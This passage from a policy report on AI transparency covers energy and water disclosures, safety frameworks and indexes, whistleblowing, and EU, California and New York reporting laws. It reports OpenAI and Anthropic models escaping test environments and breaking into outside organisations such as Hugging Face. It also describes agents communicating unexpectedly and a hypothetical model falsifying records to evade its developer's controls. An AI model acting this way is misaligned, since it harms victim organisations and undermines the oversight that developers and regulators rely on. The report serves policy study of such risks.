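Workers are also gathering the information themselves. During Meta's withdrawal from Kenya in 2026, Kinyua's association and a research foundation surveyed data workers about their pay and conditions (WageIndicator, *Life After Meta*, 2026). In late November, more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United, an international network. Dachwitz reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026) that participants asked how to organise when their contracts often forbid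 them to discuss their work. An experienced colleague from Venezuela advised them to start talking to others and collecting information. The network hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

### Energy for training, a query and a data centre

Figures for AI's use of energy and water can refer to training a model, answering one query or running a whole data centre. People often quote them interchangeably, though they measure different things.

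Researchers need to know how much energy training used to tell whether new methods reduce the environmental impact of building models. AI21 Labs' 2024 disclosure shows why they also need to know where the training took place. The company reported using 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, with emissions of between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines the effects of different greenhouse gases. The top of that emissions range is about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for a grid that burns a lot of gas or coal. The bottom is about 4 grams, which would require almost carbon-free electricity. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the emissions estimate unless they also know the source of the power.

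AI21 Labs published no figures for compute, energy or emissions in 2025, but Wan and colleagues ranked it third of 13 companies, with 66 points out of 100. It disclosed less about its environmental impact than before while remaining much more open overall than most of its rivals, so a high total score does not guarantee environmental disclosure.

Deployers and individual users mostly need to know how much energy one query uses. A bank that sends a model a million customer questions a month can multiply that figure by a million and add the result to its environmental accounts.

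Residents, water suppliers and electricity companies need figures for individual data centres. In The Dalles, Oregon, city officials went to court to stop the newspaper *The Oregonian* from finding out how much water Google's data centres used. They gave up in 2022, and the records showed that Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's consumption. That figure was more useful to residents than Google's worldwide total or its water use per query would have been, because they could use it when the city considered a new pipeline or another data centre.

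Climate campaigners need figures for each company's total energy use over several years, because emissions depend on that total. A company can halve the energy per query and still emit more if people send three times as many queries.

### What Google and Mistral published

Mistral and Google released figures for the environmental impact of single queries in the summer of 2025. Mistral's came from a life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2 that it conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. Google published its figures in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*.

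| | Google: median text prompt | Mistral: answer of 400 tokens | Mistral: training and 18 months of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | Not published | Not published |
| Emissions (CO₂ equivalent) | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams | 20,400 tonnes |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 45 millilitres | 281,000 cubic metres |

Mistral's figure for water use is about 170 times Google's, but the two are not directly comparable. Google counted only the water that cools its data centres. Mistral's life-cycle method also included water used elsewhere, such as in making the hardware. The companies also measured different models and different kinds of answer.

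Google's electricity figure included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and the building's cooling and other overheads. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, less than half Google's figure. Google left out training, users' devices and the networks that connect those devices to the data centre.

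Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google had left out the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. Critics also objected to the emissions figure, which gives Google credit for clean power it buys on contract. The local grid that supplies a data centre may burn much more coal and gas than that figure implies. Both choices make the impact look smaller, though it is right to exclude power stations when measuring only the water Google takes from a local supply.

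A bigger problem is that Google did not say how many prompts it answers. At 0.24 watt-hours each, a billion prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.3 percent of the roughly 31,000 gigawatt-hours that Google's data centres used for all purposes in 2024. Ten billion a day would use about 880 gigawatt-hours, or 3 percent. Neither estimate includes training, images, video or AI features in other products.

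Even the number of prompts would not be enough to calculate total energy use, because Google published a median. This is the energy used by the middle prompt when all are ranked by energy use, and it is unaffected by how much the largest ones use. Suppose nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth, which asks for a long piece of research, uses 10. The median is still 0.24, but the average is about 1.2, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would underestimate the total by a factor of about five.

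OpenAI has come closer to giving both numbers. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, and the company said the following month that users sent 2.5 billion prompts a day. Together these figures imply about 310 gigawatt-hours a year. But Altman did not explain what counted as an average query or which equipment he had included, so the total is only as reliable as his per-query figure.

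Mistral's emissions total has a similar gap, because it combines training with use. A billion answers of 400 tokens would have produced about 1,100 tonnes, or 6 percent of the total. Ten billion would have produced 11,400 tonnes, or more than half. Without the number of answers, a researcher can't tell whether Mistral should concentrate on making training or use more efficient.

### Rules on energy and water

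In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, 123 civil society organisations issued a statement calling for environmental reporting in the EU's AI Act. They asked for public information on the resources AI systems consume and the emissions they produce, covering training, use, and the hardware and data centres the systems run on.

The EU AI Act gives the organisations that asked for energy and water figures a small part of what they wanted. Developers must record a model's energy consumption in the technical documentation they keep for regulators, and if they don't know it, they can estimate it from the compute they used. The Act doesn't require them to publish the figure or to record water use, and it exempts most developers of open-source models. The organisations therefore can't compare the energy used to train different models, as a regulator can.

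Another EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of all but the smallest data centres to report their energy and water use every year to a European database. The public sees national totals, but the figures for individual sites are confidential. The totals are useful for planning national electricity supplies, but villagers can't use them to find out how much water a nearby data centre takes from their river. Operators also report for each building as a whole, without saying how much of the electricity was used for AI.

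In 2025, California legislators passed a bill that would have required data centres to report their water use to their local water supplier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the industry. A broader state law, SB 253, requires companies with revenues above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, starting in 2026 with those from their own operations and the electricity they buy. They must add their suppliers' emissions in 2027. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company can generally count the emissions from those computers as a supplier's, so its first report can omit much of the climate impact of its models.

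## Safety organisations and company staff on risk tests and incidents

People who worry about severe harm from AI want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid, and whether it could act against its developer's instructions. They include campaigners, policy organisations and some of the developers' own staff. They ask more about what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what happened when something went wrong than about training data, pay or electricity. Usually only the developer knows the results of its earlier tests and how its staff use unreleased models.

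### What outsiders would do with the facts

A published safety framework lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with a policy it set before seeing the test results. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards before release for any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack alone. If the next system card shows that a model succeeded in three out of ten trials, readers can ask which safeguards the developer added. A developer with no published framework could decide after seeing the same result that it was acceptable.

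The US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes some of the most detailed demands. Its plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require each developer's framework to cover chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each danger, the developer would state how it tests, why those tests are good enough, what result would require it to act, and when it will notify the federal authorities.

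Campaigners want the system card on the day of release because people can start using and misusing the model that day. Customers could read it before they choose a model, and researchers could look for dangers that the developer had not tested. In one example of outside use, Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 system cards from nine developers into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence and find gaps in it.

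Test results are hard to interpret without the methods. A model's failure to plan a cyberattack is reassuring if skilled testers spent weeks on the task, gave the model suitable tools and used a version without refusal training. It is much less reassuring if the model only refused a few requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Outsiders therefore want to know how many attempts the testers made, what tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and how well human experts did on the same task.

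They also want the names of any outside testers, the dates of the tests and the access the testers had. A government institute that tests a model six weeks before release may persuade the developer to fix a problem first. If it gets the model after release, the public has already been exposed to any problem it finds.

When a company discloses an incident, the victim can repair the damage and other developers can check whether their own models behave the same way. Regulators could compare reports from several companies to see whether a kind of failure was becoming more common.

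All of this applies to models that only the developer's staff use. A system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about harm during internal use or testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation says there is already evidence that such models can become dangerously capable before public release, so its plan treats internal use as a form of deployment.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

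Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on its abilities and risks, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without any information about safety tests. The campaign group PauseAI recorded what followed in a timeline, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April a Google executive said that the company had not published a report because the release was "experimental". On 16 April Google published a short model card that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them. According to TIME, the April update was 17 pages long and reported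 that the model had made significant, though not yet dangerous, advances in areas including hacking.

That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organised and published by PauseAI UK (2025) and addressed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. One of them was Beeban Kidron, who had led the campaign in the House of Lords for disclosure of training data. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates.

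Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but said the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The statement that the institute had tested the model was true, but many readers would have assumed the tests came before release. This is why the parliamentarians had asked for dates as well as names.

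The complaint about outside testers is stronger than the complaint about delay. Neither of the two commitments PauseAI quotes sets a deadline for publishing a report, and PauseAI says only that Google broke the "spirit" of the first. But Google had promised an explanation about the testers and then did not answer a journalist's direct questions. Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

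The letter obtained several names, but the replies quoted by TIME and Nolan contain no timetable for future reports. Hassabis has since gone further in principle, proposing in July 2026, according to Semafor, that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants AI development to slow down, grades companies on how safely they behave, with disclosure as one part of the grade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, gives a company a point for disclosing a fact, whatever the fact reveals.

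For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The survey asked about things companies seldom publish, such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. The staff sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven academics and campaigners then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and the three areas closest to the demands described above.

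| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

No company's grade for information sharing was lower than its overall grade, and most were higher. The reviewers apparently thought companies were better at disclosing their safety work than at doing it. But the two are hard to separate, because reviewers have little to grade if a company tests carefully without disclosing it.

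The reviewers mainly criticised the leading companies for changing their own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. Outsiders could document the changes because the companies had published their earlier pledges.

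The institute also told each company how to improve. It asked OpenAI, for example, to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and to assess the risks of internal use before most of its staff can use the model.

The grades are a useful summary of informed opinion, but not precise measurements. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and lets reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results. Small differences mean little, such as the one between Alibaba Cloud's D− (0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3) and xAI's F (0.65).

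### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

The public learned about it in stages:

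| Date | Source | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, blog post | An autonomous AI agent had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI, public statement | The agent was OpenAI's own models, during a test |
| By 28 July | Hugging Face, 23-page report | The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed |
| Later | OpenAI, technical report | A fuller account, including related events in May and early July |

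Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach "a significant security incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face also shared information privately. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs but said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

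Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that neither company had yet given the exact dates of the attack. OpenAI said it would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's long report with the seven bullet points OpenAI had published by then.

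OpenAI's later technical report contains information that other developers could have used earlier. In May, agents under test used a piece of software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, they compromised the same software and caused an outage. Neither event is listed as an attack on another company, so a rule that covered only harm to outsiders might have missed both. Safety groups want notice of such near misses because they can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone.

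Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post". Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that he urged the EU's AI Office to use its powers more actively. From 2 August the office would gain powers to demand documents and access to models and to fine companies that refused, although Stan put the responsible unit's staff at 36. With earlier notice, officials could have questioned OpenAI during the investigation instead of waiting for its published account.

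A legal duty to report might not have been enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported if regulators read it narrowly. It cites two more cases that came to light later, one in May involving RubyGems, which distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

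In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups wrote to US Senate leaders. They said companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary promises to be transparent, but wanted mandatory, independent audits. They also wanted models to be examined before companies use them internally.

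### How companies use AI to develop AI

Developers increasingly use their models to write code, run experiments and help design the next models. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they do this, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group wanted to give the US government a closer look at AI's part in developing new models while a federal task force was working out the government's relationship with developers.

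The group's August plan sets out in detail how such a duty could work. It would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report with the government every quarter. If the use of AI in their research changed substantially between reports, they would have to report the change within four business days. The group borrowed this arrangement from the rules for companies listed on US stock markets.

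In each report, the developer would state how much computing power it devotes to work that AI does on its own, and what share of that work a person checks. Suppose a developer's agents make 10,000 changes to its code in a week and staff check 9,000 of them. Six months later the agents make 100,000 changes a week and staff still check 9,000, so the share they check has dropped from 90 percent to 9 percent. The government would see the drop in the reports and could ask whether people still had real control over the work.

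The group gives several reasons for singling out AI research. Faster research could speed up every other danger, including cyberattacks and weapons, and leave safety rules out of date. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, which makes it harder to start collecting the information later. Finally, experts disagree about how far the process could go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on a July 2025 expert workshop, sets out these disagreements and the kinds of new evidence that could help settle them. Much of that evidence would have to come from inside the companies.

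Some of this information is already public. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes disclosures that two leading developers made in the same week of September. In November METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a study of research inside Anthropic, which redacted parts of it before publication. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the study found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up.

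Under the August plan, the public would get less than this from most of the reports. Developers would publish summaries of only the section on safety, testing and oversight, and the government would publish combined figures for the industry. That could be enough for a regulator, but it would fall short of *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which calls for companies to publish such information so that outside experts can model the trends and publish their own forecasts.

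### Security and speed

Companies can reasonably object that details of a safety test may help attackers. A report with the exact prompts that bypassed a model's safeguards, or the model's best answers about making a virus, could serve as instructions. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, since later models might train on them.

Outsiders can do most of their checking without these details. They need to know what kind of task the testers set, how hard the testers tried, what the model achieved and who was involved. In April 2025 Google refused to name its testers, which is difficult to defend on security grounds because it gave several names to a magazine four months later. Developers could give the dangerous details to a government office in confidence, and hold back information about a security flaw until it is fixed. Hugging Face had as much reason as anyone to fear a second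 attack, but it still published 23 pages on the first about two weeks after that attack ended.

Companies also say that good reports take time. This is a fair point about incidents, because an account written in the first few days may be wrong. But a company can issue a short notice first and a full report later, as Hugging Face did. The August plan would also protect developers that correct mistakes in their filings in good faith.

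The argument is weaker for system cards, since the developer chooses the release date. Google said it had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could have published the results with the model, even if it planned further changes. OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day of release.

*AI Model Facts*, by a16z, an investment firm that backs start-ups, argues that small companies lack the lawyers and policy staff to deal with reporting rules that differ from state to state. The thresholds in the August plan would exempt nearly all such companies.

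### What staff can disclose

Employees may know about a skipped test or an unreported incident long before anyone else. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

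The letter asked companies to stop using such agreements to silence criticism about risks, and to encourage open criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. If those routes failed, it asked companies not to punish staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing trade secrets unnecessarily.

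Legislators have since granted part of this. California's law on the most advanced models, whose implementation Ziosi (2026) examines in *Trust but Verify*, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing the most severe risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators. According to Gao, the EU's AI Office has set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies.

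The Future of Life Institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. It judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism.

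## What governments require and who receives it

Governments can force a developer to disclose its safety tests and decide who receives the information, while campaigners and employees can usually only press for disclosure. Governments want the information for several reasons, and each reason requires different facts and a different recipient.

| Aim | What the government wants disclosed | Main recipient | Example |
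|---|---|---|---|
| Protect consumers | That a chatbot is a machine or an image is artificial | The person using it | EU labelling rules |
| Manage severe risks | Risk tests, safety frameworks and incidents | Officials, with part published | State laws in California and New York |
| Help customers obey the law | A model's abilities, limits, size and data sources | Deployers | EU documents for deployers |
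| Inform later laws | How often things go wrong, and in what way | Legislators and the public | California's yearly incident totals |
| Control content | Sources of training data and answers to sensitive questions | The internet regulator | China's registration rules |

Consumers need the least technical information. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission's overview *AI Act* gives the example of a job applicant who can't find out why an AI system turned them down. To explain that decision, the employer may need information from the developer of the underlying model.

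If a model helps someone attack a power station, emergency staff need the details within hours, but legislators deciding a year later whether to tighten the law mostly need to know how many such cases there were. California therefore requires developers to report the most serious incidents to its emergency office, which will publish anonymous totals each year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

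### From promises to laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to let outside experts test their models, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on their public record of keeping these promises. OpenAI received 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent.

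The White House soon made part of this compulsory. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected its weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The companies' promises did not formally end, but the companies no longer had to make these reports.

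Canada's government presented its voluntary code of September 2023 as a stopgap until Parliament passed an AI law. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended early, and the code remained voluntary.

In a code of conduct agreed in October 2023 under the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries asked developers to report publicly on significant new models. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire about how companies identify risks, test models and handle incidents. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published their answers by that April. The common questions make the companies easier to compare, but each company decides how much detail to give and faces no penalty for leaving something out. Most of the answers describe general procedures rather than particular models.

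Legislators later required by law much of what companies had promised. For example, companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and California has required the largest developers to do so since January 2026.

### What the EU's regulators, deployers and public receive

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most information and the public the least. Annex XI lists what a developer must record for the AI Office and national authorities, and Annex XII lists what it must give deployers. The public gets the training-data summary.

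| Fact | Regulators, on request | Deployers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type and origin of training data | Yes | Yes | In the summary |
| Amount of training data | Number of data points | No | A broad range |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute | Yes | No | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes, or an estimate | No | No |
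| Test results | Yes, in more detail for models with systemic risk | Only what they need to understand abilities and limits | No |

OpenAI refused to publish the size of GPT-4, partly because of competition. The Act requires developers to disclose a new model's size to deployers as well as regulators, and some deployers may be competitors. The Act lets developers protect trade secrets when they inform deployers, and they have a strong reason to rely on that exception because a number that thousands of customers know is hard to keep secret. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that deployers can complain to the Commission if they don't receive the documents they need.

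Developers report training compute only in their documentation for regulators, though Our World in Data wants them to publish it. The AI Office could collect the figures from every developer and study how much of AI's progress comes from computing power, but it must keep each company's figure confidential.

Developers of the most advanced models must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, although Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a blog post. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model. They need to publish a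 summary only if it would help to assess or reduce the risks.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must say what it wants, why, and by when.

If a developer's answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also investigate after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 outside experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to obey the rules, reduce a serious danger, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

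Under Article 101, the maximum fine for breaking the underlying rules also applies to withholding information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

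The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they fail. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compared this position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, when it opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. The Commission did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening the case. If AI cases take as long, a developer could release several generations of models before the Commission decides whether the developer disclosed enough about the first.

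Staffing may be a tighter limit than the law. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July 2026. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38. If all 38 had joined that unit, it would have had more than 70 people. But the New York Times put the office's safety unit at about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Perhaps the 38 were the whole unit, or most of the new staff had not yet started. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

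The office's first formal requests, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties. In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

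On 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

The companies may have a good legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research before release, so a company could argue that its duties had not begun. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, so the Commission could argue that a company that lets a model reach the internet during a test has failed to do this. That case would be much easier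 to make if the model were already on the market.

Even when the Act clearly applies, the AI Office starts with what companies report about themselves. In an open letter in November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups asked the EU to strengthen its ability to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to check these claims, but a unit of about 40 people can examine only a few models thoroughly.

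### "Trust but verify" in California

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. Academics from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment led the work. Rishi Bommasani, who also leads the transparency index, was one of the two lead writers. The academics published the final version in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

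The report argues that legislators can't yet write detailed safety rules with much confidence, because experts disagree about how likely severe harm is and the methods for testing models are still immature. But it also argues that waiting for a disaster would be risky, because early decisions about a technology can be hard to reverse, and it gives the early internet as an example.

It proposes requiring companies to disclose more now, so that customers can make better choices and legislators can write better laws later. Legislators would use the disclosures as evidence when deciding what else to regulate. A disclosure law can therefore be worth passing even if officials don't yet know what level of risk to forbid.

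The report also explains why companies' statements are not enough, citing tobacco companies that knew more about the harm from smoking than they told the public. It therefore recommends protecting employees who report problems and outside researchers who test models in good faith, and collecting reports of harm after a model's release. These sources can reveal a danger that a developer has missed or concealed. The report also advises legislators to revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, since a figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP may become a poor measure of danger.

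Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found that California's new law, SB 53, adopted key elements of the report. The law adopted more of the report's recommendations on disclosure than on outside checks. It protects some employees and requires incident reports, but it does not protect outside testers from lawsuits or require an audit.

### California's and New York's laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored the bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December, on condition that legislators rewrote it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without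 adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |
| Published | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | The same |
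| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The transparency report is similar to a system card. According to Brookings, a developer must publish it before releasing or modifying a model, and it must cover the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. In both states, the largest developers must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. Under these laws, Google could still leave out the names of outside testers, as it did at first for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that both states require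 identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can write each document once.

Officials can enforce the frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and then skips the test, California can fine it. The state can also fine a company for materially misleading statements about these risks. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The laws would therefore make it easier to see when companies abandon their safety pledges, as several did before July 2026, but would not necessarily stop them.

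California's officials also receive information that the public doesn't. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and why.

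New York gives its regulator a larger role. The new office can write further rules, will publish annual reports from 2028, and will charge large developers fees to fund its work. Alston & Bird point out that it can regulate these developers even if they have nothing to do with finance.

The fines in both states are small for these companies. A developer with annual turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost such a company much more than the state's fine.

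### One incident under the 72-hour and 15-day rules

Suppose a developer covered by both laws uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, security staff confirm that the model has been falsifying records to hide its attempts to get around the company's controls. It did this during ordinary work, not in a test. Nobody is in immediate danger, but the company concludes that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. This would be a critical safety incident under both laws.

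The company must report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and to California by Tuesday 16 March. If the model had instead interfered with hospital equipment and put patients' lives at risk, the deadline in both states would be 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March.

California asks only for the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could supply all of this within 72 hours and send a fuller account later, which weakens the main argument for 15 days, that companies need time to find out what happened. The company in the example has to write a report for New York by Thursday anyway, and could send it to California the same day. The longer deadline could delay a warning to California's officials while saving the company very little work.

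The public might never learn the company's name, because California publishes only anonymous, combined information about incidents. This incident could appear as part of a total in an annual report.

A bigger gap in both laws is that they treat a model's escape from its developer's control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only on separate grounds, if the agents had deceived the company in a way that greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Companies that sign the EU's broader code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

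### Audits in Illinois

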